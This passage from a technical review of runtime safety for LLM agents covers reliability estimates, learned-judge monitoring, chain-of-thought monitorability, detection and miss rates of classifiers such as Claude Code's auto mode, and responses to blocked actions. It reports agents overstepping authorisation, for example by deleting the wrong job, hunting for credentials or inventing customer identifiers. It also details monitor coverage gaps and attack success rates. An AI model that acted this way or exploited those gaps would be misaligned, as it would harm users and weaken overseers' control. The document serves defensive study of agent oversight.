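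Bensalem and colleagues illustrate the reliability of the whole system with assumed values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers.

| Calculation | Probability that all three layers succeed |
|---|---|
| Assumption-free floor | 0.770 |
| Product under independence | 0.787 |
| Floor plus the chance that each pair of layers fails together | 0.830 |
| Exact formula based on all overlaps between failures | 0.826 |
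| Chain rule, if earlier layers make later ones more reliable | 0.857 |

The third row is not a valid lower bound, because it exceeds the exact value in the fourth row by 0.004, the chance that all three layers fail together. Adding only two of the three pairs would give a valid lower bound of 0.81. The last two rows are both exact formulas for the same probability, so their different results show that the assumed inputs are inconsistent. The chain rule is still the most useful formula for the proposal, because each of its factors describes one layer working on what the previous layer let through.

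A weak layer limits the reliability of the whole system. If the operational layer's reliability falls to 0.75, the floor drops to 0.62, and raising the other two layers to 0.99 brings it only to 0.73.

One alternative Bensalem and colleagues discuss is training safe behaviour into the model. They consider training useful alongside contracts and doubt that it could meet the demands of certification alone, but accept that this is an open question. Another alternative is to insist on guarantees that hold every time. They prefer these where possible, but consider them ill-defined for a whole system whose model and surroundings both vary unpredictably. That may be true of the care robot, but the shop can still have an absolute guarantee for a narrow rule, such as the $100 limit, and use probabilities for the rest.

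A more practical objection is that three checks in sequence may be too slow for a fast control loop. Bensalem and colleagues limit their proposal to agents whose planning takes longer than the checks. They also acknowledge that a layer could meet its safety guarantee by blocking everything, and that their framework has no theory of how to balance safety against usefulness.

### Why the probabilities are hard to estimate

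The steps of an agent's run are not independent trials. If the orchestrator misreads the order number at step 2, every later step may concern the wrong order. The 2,000 steps in a hundred twenty-step runs may therefore provide little more evidence than 100 trials. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) reports a related effect on benchmark questions. When a model answered a set of questions with the same random seed or the same worked examples in its prompt, its errors on different questions tended to occur together. Independently drawn answers showed no such pattern. An agent's steps share more than a seed or worked examples, because each builds on the same conversation.

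Treating a complete run as one trial avoids much of this problem. Bhardwaj and colleagues found little dependence between successive missions, and calculated that cutting the effective sample size by a third would change their certified floors by at most 2.7 percentage points.

Testing components separately also needs far more data than testing the whole chain. Suppose the shop wants 95% confidence that a twenty-step chain succeeds at least 80% of the time, and suppose no test fails. To use the assumption-free floor, the shop must show that each step is at least 99% reliable and divide the 5% allowance for error among the twenty steps. That takes about 600 tests of each step, or 12,000 in total, whereas fourteen runs of the whole chain would be enough. Separate tests may also use tidier inputs than a component receives from other components in operation, in which case they measure the wrong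 probability.

A model update makes the old probability estimates unreliable. Bensalem and colleagues point out that the contracts carry over to a new model, but engineers must estimate the probabilities again from new runs. The update can change how often components fail together as well as how often each one fails. If the shop's writer and reviewer use the same hosted model, one update changes both components. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each certificate to one set of model versions, one mix of tasks and one arrangement of components, and leave open how quickly it becomes outdated as conditions drift.

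Some statistical methods tolerate dependence between steps, and others remain valid under continuous checking. According to Bensalem and colleagues, none yet handles changing behaviour, different kinds of layers and a shared underlying model at once.

Reliability estimates from ordinary use also don't hold under attack. If the database agent handles 99% of ordinary order notes correctly, an attacker who finds a note from the other 1% can use it repeatedly.

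## Monitoring behaviour with learned judges

Measuring reliability requires deciding whether the result of each run was acceptable. In the experiments on correlated failures, ordinary code did this. Code can't decide whether the shop's messaging agent misled a customer about a broken lamp, or whether thirty customers with $95 refunds are really one person. For such questions, operators use a *learned judge*, a model that reads part of a trace and returns a verdict or a score. It can be a small classifier trained on labelled examples or a general language model with written instructions. If the score passes a threshold, the software around the judge stops the action or sends the trace to a person.

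A learned judge can help detect when a coding agent, which writes and runs software for a user, does something the user didn't authorise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several examples adapted from the company's log. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job on a shared cluster whose name looked most similar. Another agent ran into a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Both agents used ordinary commands that they were able to run, but the users hadn't authorised those uses. A rule against deleting jobs would also block deletions that users want, so the check has to compare the action with the request.

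In the shop, a refund for an undamaged lamp can pass every gate. A judge that reads the customer's email could still flag the refund, because the customer complains only about the colour.

### What the judge reads

Showing the judge more of the trace doesn't always help. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, because they might persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous, and tool results, because they can contain injected instructions. When Anthropic added both back, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest of these actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Because the chosen design omits tool results, the classifier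 can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

Delegation needs separate checks because a subagent treats its caller as its user, so every delegated task looks authorised. Claude Code runs the classifier when an agent delegates work, and again on the subagent's full history of actions when the subagent returns its results.

Missing context also causes false alarms. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a model to extract cases from 20,574 real coding sessions where the agent had let the developer down. When the researchers inspected 100 of these records by hand, they found two recurring errors. The model flagged departures from its own expectations even when the developer hadn't complained, and it attributed failures to the agent based on files or tool calls missing from the log. The researchers added a second pass, in which a model checks each claim against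 the quoted evidence.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a second model can read it and flag problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) calls this chain-of-thought monitoring. This monitoring can reveal a bad purpose behind an action that looks harmless, while a judge that reads the model's actions can catch a harmful call whose written reasoning looks innocent. Anthropic therefore describes the two methods as complementary.

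It is harder to say how much the reasoning reveals. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and *monitorable* if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour. A model might give a false account of how it chose an amount and still write that it plans to skip the approval. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one property doesn't establish the other. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites an evaluation in which readers tried to predict whether answers were correct. How much seeing the reasoning helped depended substantially on how strong the reader was and how much of the prompt it could see, so a result for one monitor may not hold for another. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), monitoring can fail even on tasks that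 a model can't do without writing out its reasoning.

Some benchmarks test whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. A low score suggests that a model lacks this control and would probably find it hard to mislead a monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) identifies limitations in these benchmarks and warns against relying too heavily on low scores, though its experiments don't show any model deliberately evading a monitor.

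Training can also make the reasoning less informative. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write it even when its behaviour is bad. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded written reasoning while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but expects that enough such pressure would cause one.

### Before the action or after it

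A synchronous judge holds each action until it has given a verdict, so the delay and cost it adds matter. Auto mode reduces both with two stages. A fast filter answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the classifier then reasons at length about the actions the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. However, adding the second stage raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases.

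OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, confines most actions to a sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.

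In delayed review, also called offline monitoring, a judge reads transcripts after the actions have run. This can't prevent the harm it finds, but it doesn't slow the agent, and the judge can use the whole session or compare many sessions. Only delayed review would reveal the thirty accounts with $95 refunds, because each refund looks normal on its own. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use delayed review on the agents that they use for their own research. Models flag suspicious transcripts, and people examine them and decide how to respond.

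### Four evaluations of the same conversations

Deployed services rarely have a correct answer to compare a conversation with, so they often let a judge decide whether it went well. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested this practice on 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents. Im scored every conversation in four ways:

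- *Native scoring*, the benchmark's own method, compares the final database and the required actions with the correct answer.
- A *judge*, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript and tool calls and returns pass or fail.
- A *judge with the policy* is the same model, but it also reads the company's rules.
- A *boundary check*, which is ordinary code, compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether a change happened.

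The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. In almost all the disagreements, the judge passed a conversation that native scoring failed. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed. In one of those 929, a customer asked to cancel a booking that the policy didn't allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it, and the conversation ended politely.

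Native scoring can be wrong too, so two people labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They found 53 in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database, and 55 that were entirely correct. Im also tried a much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, on these conversations.

| Evaluator | Wrong decisions caught (of 53) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
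|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, with or without the policy | 6 to 9 | 0 or 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 51 | 40 |
| Boundary check | 24 | 2 |
| Native scoring | 40 | 9 |

The policy made Sol far stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones, much like the second model on SOPBench that blocked most permitted requests.

Im emphasises that the boundary check caught all 11 forbidden database changes in the sample, while GPT-4.1 mini passed 10 or 11 of them and Sol without the policy passed 6. This comparison unfairly favours the check, because a change counted among the 11 only if the task called for no change, which is what the check tests. The benchmark also specifies whether a change is due, which is the hardest fact to establish in practice. Im suggests that companies could specify for each type of request whether a change should follow,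 but a refund request should lead to a payment only if the lamp really arrived broken. On the wider set of 53 wrong decisions, Sol caught more than the check did but raised more false alarms. Most of the wrong decisions the check missed were changes that were due but had the wrong content or came at the wrong time.

Even people found it hard to judge whether the agent had followed the policy. The two annotators agreed on 65% of conversations at first and 74% after settling on a narrower criterion. None of the four evaluators matched the final labels better than a rule that always answers "compliant". A company that wants to measure its judge on this question would first have to get its own staff to agree on the labels.

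Im also had GPT-4.1 mini check database changes before they happened. Without this check, forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of conversations, and none of the three versions of the check reduced that rate significantly. The checking model also rejected legitimate requests, partly because Im's software passed it only the first 800 characters of each message. In one retail conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950 of a tool result, and the model rejected a permitted change five times, mostly on the ground that nothing showed the order was still pending.

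### Why most alarms are false when harm is rare

A judge with a low error rate can still raise mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of actions that are harmful, r the *recall*, which is the share of harmful actions that the judge flags, and f the *false alarm rate*, which is the share of harmless actions that it flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful and recall is 95%. A system that takes a million actions a day would produce these results:

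| False alarm rate | Harms caught | Harms missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 8.7% |

If a person needs five minutes to review each alarm, reviewing the alarms in the first row takes about 105 people working eight-hour days, and those in the second about 11. Better recall would hardly change this. Even if a judge caught all 100 harms, 99% of its alarms would be false if its false alarm rate stayed at 1%.

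With its measured error rates and the same assumed share of harmful actions, the two-stage classifier would raise about 4,000 false alarms a day and miss 17 harmful actions. About 2% of its alarms would be real. The fast filter alone would miss only about 7 harmful actions but raise 85,000 false alarms.

Another way to improve the ratio is to give the judge fewer harmless actions to review. In OpenAI's snapshot, 7.2% of actions reached the reviewer. If these included all the harmful actions, one reviewed action in 720 would be harmful instead of one in 10,000. About 12% of alarms from a judge with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would then be correct, slightly more than if the false alarm rate were cut tenfold instead. The sandbox is an interface guarantee, so here a fixed rule makes the learned judge more useful. However, the calculation assumes that every harmful action reaches the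 reviewer. As Trębacz and colleagues point out, a model could act harmfully inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never receives the action.

### Choosing a threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more harm and raises more false alarms. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall for an agent that reviews code, because users bypass tools that are slow or noisy. It weighs the expected benefit of a finding against the cost of checking it and the damage from a false alarm. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, B the loss it would prevent, V the cost of checking it and D the damage if it is false, the alarm is worth raising when

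pB > V + (1 − p)D

Suppose an alarm in the shop could prevent an $80 loss, costs $2 to check, and does $3 of damage if it delays an honest customer. In the first row of the table above, the expected benefit of an alarm is $0.75 and the expected cost is $4.97, so the alarms aren't worth raising. In the second row, the benefit is $6.94 and the cost is $4.74, so the alarms are worth raising. The threshold should depend on what is at stake, since a possible leak of the whole customer database would be worth investigating even at a one-in-a-hundred chance.

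The same score may also mean different things when it comes from different models. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models on 2,904 coding sessions into which another model had inserted failures. The models scored the sessions from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic). In one session, the user had asked only for a bug fix and tests, but the agent ran a full production process and changed live data. The reference score was 8, while GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2. GPT-5.5 also gave a 7 to a session with a reference score of 2, in which the agent had saved a website token that is public by design. If an operator switched judges but kept the threshold for human review at 7, people would review different sessions.

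Averaging scores from different providers' models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, because repeated calls share the same bias. This is consistent with the evidence on shared errors. The reference scores came from a more elaborate set of models that had information about the inserted failures. The study therefore measures agreement with those models, although the researchers agreed with them in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

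### How much traffic the monitors cover

Recall applies only to what the judge reads. A monitor that reads a random 5% of actions and flags 95% of the harmful ones among them catches 4.75% of all harmful actions, so it would miss about 95 of the 100 in the example. Sampling works much better for faults that recur. If an agent makes the same mistake 100 times, the chance that the monitor flags it at least once is

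1 − (1 − 0.0475)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

provided that the chances are independent. A small sample can therefore show that the messaging agent is often rude, but it would probably miss a single leak of the customer database.

Some gaps in coverage are accidental rather than the result of deliberate sampling. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a pilot assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed all calls by subagents and all traffic outside Claude Code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has expanded offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Logging can also fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled both the blocking and the logging of flagged content. Another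 model later scanned the raw transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of them. Automated filters choose those 50, which may be enough if the filters reliably keep the serious cases. But GovAI points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, not how many of those attacks reach a person after the later filters. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies publish the missing figures, along with the share of traffic they monitor and the delay between an attack and its detection.

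### Why a detection rate holds only for its test

Auto mode has several published miss rates, and they differ widely.

| Harmful actions in the test | Share missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands planted in a coding study | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

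Anthropic changed the classifier between some of these tests, but the choice of cases probably matters more. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the independent stress test in the last row. The test's 128 scenarios covered jobs such as cleaning up branches and restarting services, and placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other. Some unauthorised actions never reached the classifier, and it missed 70.3% of those that did. This is consistent with what Anthropic found in its own misses. In most of them, the classifier identified the danger but treated something the user had said, such as "clean up the PR", as consent to an action it didn't cover. The 17% is also uncertain, because with 52 cases a 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

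Results for OpenAI's reviewer vary similarly. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of artificial overeager actions and 99.3% of artificial prompt injections in three categories of attack. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer. The reviewer therefore seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would have worked, though some attacks may have used browser actions that it never received. In the same test, no attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but this is little evidence of the classifier's effectiveness because only 0.09% succeeded without it.

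Failures of a kind that a monitor wasn't built for are even harder to detect. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) measured recall on such failures. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, a guard model caught 38.8% of them. Adding two detectors that respond to unusual inputs raised this to 44.8%.

A little algebra explains why no such figure is a lower bound. If D(k) is the share of harmful test cases of kind k, and r(k) is the judge's recall on that kind, the measured recall is

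r = Σ D(k) r(k)

Suppose the judge catches every case of the kinds that make up 95% of the test but misses every case of the other kinds. Its measured recall is 95%, but an attacker who uses only the kinds it misses will never trigger an alarm. Trębacz and colleagues therefore don't expect this class of system to provide deterministic guarantees.

A judge without a guarantee may still be better than the check it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed an agent's commands, one of which was clearly dangerous. The testers stopped the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own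 projects, but people approve 97% of permission prompts in real use.

### What fixed rules miss

Defenders of learned judges can reply that interface rules also miss whatever they don't express, as the general approval rules did on R-Judge. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (2026) turns the objection into a bound. Suppose attacks fall into separate patterns, and list the patterns' probabilities from largest to smallest as p₁, p₂ and so on. A monitor with n fixed rules, each covering at most one pattern, has

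recall ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

With 50 equally common patterns and ten rules, recall can't exceed 20%.

The bound assumes that each rule covers only one pattern, meaning one pair of triggering and completing events. This assumption is reasonable for a rule such as "no payment straight after reading an untrusted email", but not for a limit on the effect itself. For example, the shop's $100 gate covers every pattern that ends in a refund above $100 through the refund tool. The shop can't write a comparable rule for misleading emails or refunds on undamaged lamps, but a judge that catches most of these cases still prevents losses that the gate would let through.

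## What happens after an action is blocked

An alarm prevents a loss only if a safe response is still possible. If a judge flags a bad refund before payment, the shop can withhold the money, but after payment it has to get the money back. Some systems can't safely stop at all. An aircraft, for example, still needs something to fly it after software rejects the autopilot's command.

### Refusing, retrying and substituting

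Refusing an action works well when doing nothing is safe, as with an unapproved $900 refund, but badly when it leaves a task half done, such as when a gate blocks the confirmation email after the money has been sent. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) gives agents the option to quit when every other action looks risky. Quitting relies on the agent to recognise the risk, so it can't replace a gate.

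The software can also explain the refusal and let the agent try again. The wording of the explanation can greatly affect how often the agent repeats the blocked action. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied four small open models after a gate had blocked an action that had become unsafe, so any repeat would be unsafe too. When the notice said only that the data had changed and included a possibly outdated copy, the agents tried again after 48.2% of blocks. Supplying the current data reduced this to 26.6%, saying that a precondition had failed reduced it to 5.2%, and naming the failed condition reduced it to 1.6%. The gate would have blocked these retries as well, but each one wastes time.

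An agent that stops repeating a bad call may still not find a good one. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate whose rules and decision procedure are written in Lean, using five Qwen models on τ²-bench. When the gate returned only a notice that it hadn't executed the call, agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 5.5% of the denied actions. When it also returned the broken rule and a hint, the share rose to 9.1%. Agents shouldn't carry out every denied action, though, because 344 of the 1,613 denials concerned something that the agent had already done or that the policy didn't allow at all.

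Software can sometimes correct a blocked call. Sankar and colleagues searched for small changes to the 252 calls that the gate had denied because of a wrong argument value. For 88 of them, Lean found a change and proved that the policy permits it, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the order's original payment method. The search ran on recorded conversations, so nobody knows how agents or customers would have reacted. The proof covers only the policy, so engineers still have to define which changes preserve the customer's intent. Such changes probably include redirecting a refund to the original card but not cutting a $900 refund to $100.

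### Handing over to a person

A staff member can settle cases that no rule covers, if one is available. Sankar and colleagues also ran their gate on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, in sessions that could read records but could not get permission to change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes, completion stayed at about 75%.

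Sending every action to a person for review can make the system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that safety peaks when the agent sends only some of its actions for review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

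The handover also takes time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge the request, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. If the shop's staff need twenty minutes to pick up a case, the orchestrator shouldn't be able to issue refunds on it during that time.

### Undoing an action

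The shop can exactly reverse some actions, such as changing a field in its own database. For others, it can only compensate. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification, and counts completed financial settlements as irreversible. If the shop refunds the wrong customer, it can ask for the money back but can't make the customer return it.

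The saga pattern, a standard method for long transactions, pairs each step with a compensating step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this pattern to agents and requires explicit permission for any action that has no compensating step. It also warns that undoing one agent's work is difficult when other agents have acted since. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) points out that even a reversible action can do harm before it is reversed.

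*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. The shop should therefore put its strictest gates before payments and emails, which are hard to undo, and can rely more on delayed monitoring for changes to its own records.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a well-developed control engineering method for systems that can't just stop. It lets an unverified *advanced controller* run the system until a *decision module* determines that a simpler, verified *baseline controller* must take over. For example, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the baseline controller for aircraft ground-collision avoidance as a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

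The switch to the baseline controller has to happen before any safety rule is broken. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines *recoverable* states as safe states from which the baseline controller keeps the system in recoverable states forever. The decision module lets the advanced controller continue only if the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next check.

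Suppose a warehouse robot moves at up to 2 m/s, and its baseline controller brakes at 1 m/s². From full speed it needs

2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

to stop. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the module must switch once an obstacle is less than 2.2 metres ahead. A monitor that raised the alarm at 1 metre would correctly identify the danger, but the robot would still hit the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s.

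For the guarantee to hold, engineers must verify that the baseline controller keeps the system in R and that the decision module switches in time, but they don't need to prove anything about the advanced controller. The system must also start in R, and the model of its motion must be accurate enough. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) adds that both trusted parts must run correctly in every control cycle, so the guarantee no longer holds if an operating-system crash stops either one.

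*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxed one of these requirements by replacing the advance proof about the baseline controller with checks during operation. But the usefulness of any version depends on its estimate of R. If the estimate is too cautious, the robot will spend much of its time braking for distant obstacles.

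### Why software agents rarely have a safe controller

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt ideas like Simplex to language-model agents. Engineers can't calculate which states are recoverable, because no equation predicts what a customer or a courier's agent will do next, as known equations do for a robot's motion. No simple, verified program can take over an arbitrary half-finished conversation and bring it to a good end, and no controller can undo a harmful email once it has been sent.

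Some narrow rules do have a safe controller. For the $100 limit, the controller can refuse all further refunds, because if no excessive refund has gone out yet, none will. The gate is then a very simple case of Simplex.

Enforcing the rule that a confirmation must follow within ten minutes requires a controller that acts, such as code that sends a standard email if the messaging agent hasn't sent one. If sending takes at most a minute, the code must take over by minute nine. No similar fallback exists for the rule "treat the customer fairly".

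A system can use the same design without getting the same guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) puts a gate in front of infrastructure changes that agents propose, but acknowledges that its assurance about what those changes mean is still probabilistic.

### An explicit set of responses

Even without a full fallback controller, a company can decide in advance which response each failure requires. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a *runtime assurance contract* for this, with eight possible responses.

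| Move | Example in the shop |
|---|---|
| Execute | Ask the database agent for the order |
| Verify | Check the price against the order table |
| Retry | Repeat a lookup that timed out |
| Switch | Read the price with ordinary code instead |
| Escalate | Ask staff to decide |
| Defer | Hold the refund until staff are available |
| Act | Pay the refund |
| Stop | End the attempt without paying |

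The system may act only if every mandatory gate passes, and an unknown result counts as a failure. Each retry counts toward a fixed limit. Once the limit is reached, the system can only escalate, defer or stop. If no qualified reviewer can answer by the deadline, it must defer or stop, and may never approve the action automatically. An approval covers one exact version of a request, so if the orchestrator changes the amount from $80 to $95 after staff approve, it needs a new approval.

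Zabolotnii contrasts separate gates with adding up risk scores. In one vendor's published example, the software quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be requesting credentials gets a weight of 0.45 for that risk, so it scores 0.38 and passes. Zabolotnii proves that if every signal is yes or no and each can occur alone, the weighted sum makes the same decisions as separate gates exactly when the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, because any one signal is then enough to block.

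The evidence for the contract comes from constructed cases. In 18 hand-written scenarios, the full contract always made the specified move, while a version with no memory of earlier steps did so in 12. However, a separately written program with the same features matched the contract on all 72 attempts in a later test, so the benefit comes from the features, not the contract format. In a blind test, the gates missed 16 of the 62 violations they should have recognised, and a good choice of response can't help if no gate detects the violation.

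### The verifier tax

Blocking and retrying cost money. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this cost over 2,970 customer-service conversations from τ-bench, using the small open models GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. One agent called tools directly. Two others planned each step and submitted a proposed action to a verifier. In one of these two, the verifier also had the company's policy rules. Both could revise a rejected proposal.

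The table compares the direct agent with the one whose verifier had the policy rules. Success means the conversation ended with the correct database, and safe success means it also contained no violation.

| Model and domain | Success, direct | Safe success, direct | Success, verifier | Safe success, verifier | Tokens used, relative to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 2.8× |
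| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% | 2.6× |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% | 2.2× |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2.0× |

Sah and colleagues emphasise that verifiers intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions while safe success stayed below 5% in most settings. But safe success was already close to zero without a verifier, so the verifier didn't cause the low figures. Overall success barely changed. Token use did rise, though part of the increase came from the planning step, which the direct agent lacked.

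The study also reports that recovery after a block ranged from 21% down to nearly zero. These rates are weaker evidence than they seem that agents can't respond to a rejection, because most of the failures would probably have happened anyway. Among conversations with a verifier, those with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for those with neither. The zero for GPT-OSS-20B in retail is also based on only three safety rejections.

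Two of Sah and colleagues' design choices look troubling. The same small model served as planner, actor and verifier, so the verifier probably shared many of the actor's blind spots. And after three rejections in one turn, the software carried out the last proposal anyway. In a real shop, an agent could get any refund through by proposing it repeatedly. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) is safer because it blocks the call permanently when the retries run out and sends a person the full history. Forced acceptance had little effect on Sah and colleagues' results, however. It occurred in only 28 conversations, and counting those as failures removed one success.

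The verifier's instructions may matter more. Most violations involved invented identifiers. In one conversation without a verifier, the customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test system gave it access to an account. Where a verifier was used, its instructions required it to approve every search of this kind. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that accepts an identifier only if it came from an earlier tool result. This gate would not need a language model.

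### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

ContrAgent scored much higher on SOPBench, with 90% success and 98% safety, but the two studies differ in almost every respect. ContrAgent supervised a much stronger agent and could use the benchmark's structured constraints. SOPBench's safety score also measures only whether a forbidden action happens, whereas a τ-bench conversation counts as unsafe if it contains a single guessed identifier.

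A fair comparison of checkers would change only the checker and keep the agent, tasks, rules, block messages, retry limit and scoring the same. Xiao and colleagues came closer to this by comparing their contracts with a model judge on the same SOPBench agent and tasks, though the two checkers may not have received the rules in the same form.

Sankar and colleagues ran several guards on τ²-bench with the same five agent models. One guard, ToolSafe, is a learned model that gives the agent feedback.

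| Guard | Tasks completed | Conversations with a forbidden change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 2.0% |
| ToolSafe | 71.6% | 1.6% |
| Progent | 66.9% | 2.6% |
| LeanGuard, bare denial | 68.9% | 0.0% |
| LeanGuard, with feedback | 70.9% | 0.0% |

LeanGuard's count of zero forbidden changes is unsurprising, because its own policy defines which changes are forbidden. The more useful result is that a strict gate with feedback lowered task completion by only 1.8 percentage points overall, a difference that could be due to chance. The drop in retail was 7.9 points. Agents rarely recovered after a denied action here either, so a low recovery rate doesn't necessarily mean that blocking greatly reduces task completion.

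### The cost of blocking safe actions

A gate can also block a safe action. Suppose staff approve the $80 refund, and someone edits the order record just before payment. The gate must block the refund if the edit withdraws the approval, but blocking it has no benefit if the edit only adds a delivery note.

Zheng and colleagues compared three ways to handle such changes, using sixteen infrastructure operations on a PostgreSQL database. An *epoch guard* blocks the action if anything in the database has changed. A *version guard* blocks it if the relevant record has changed. A *predicate guard* rechecks the conditions for the action. They tested each guard on 3,520 scripted attempts, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

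| Guard | Harmless changes that led to a block | Attempts completed safely | Unsafe changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
| Epoch | 100% | 29.0% | 0% |
| Version | 80% | 38.1% | 0% |
| Predicate | 0% | 74.4% | 0% |

The two blunter guards prevented every unsafe change, but fewer attempts finished safely with them than with no guard. The researchers chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, so the drop could be much smaller in a real shop. The predicate guard avoided this trade-off and added little delay, with a median check time of 0.19 milliseconds.

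The predicate guard's weakness is that someone has to list the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that their conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that expired after the agent had read it. The predicate guard let all five through, while the epoch and version guards blocked the three that changed the record itself. The shop could therefore check its listed conditions and also send a refund to staff when a field it doesn't recognise has changed.

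The version guard also worked reliably only when the software recorded which version the agent had read. When the guard relied on the version number in the model's request, it let unsafe changes through in 4.9% of decisions on proposals from three models. The models sometimes wrote the wrong number, which occasionally matched the new version of the record.

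## Checking design assumptions during operation

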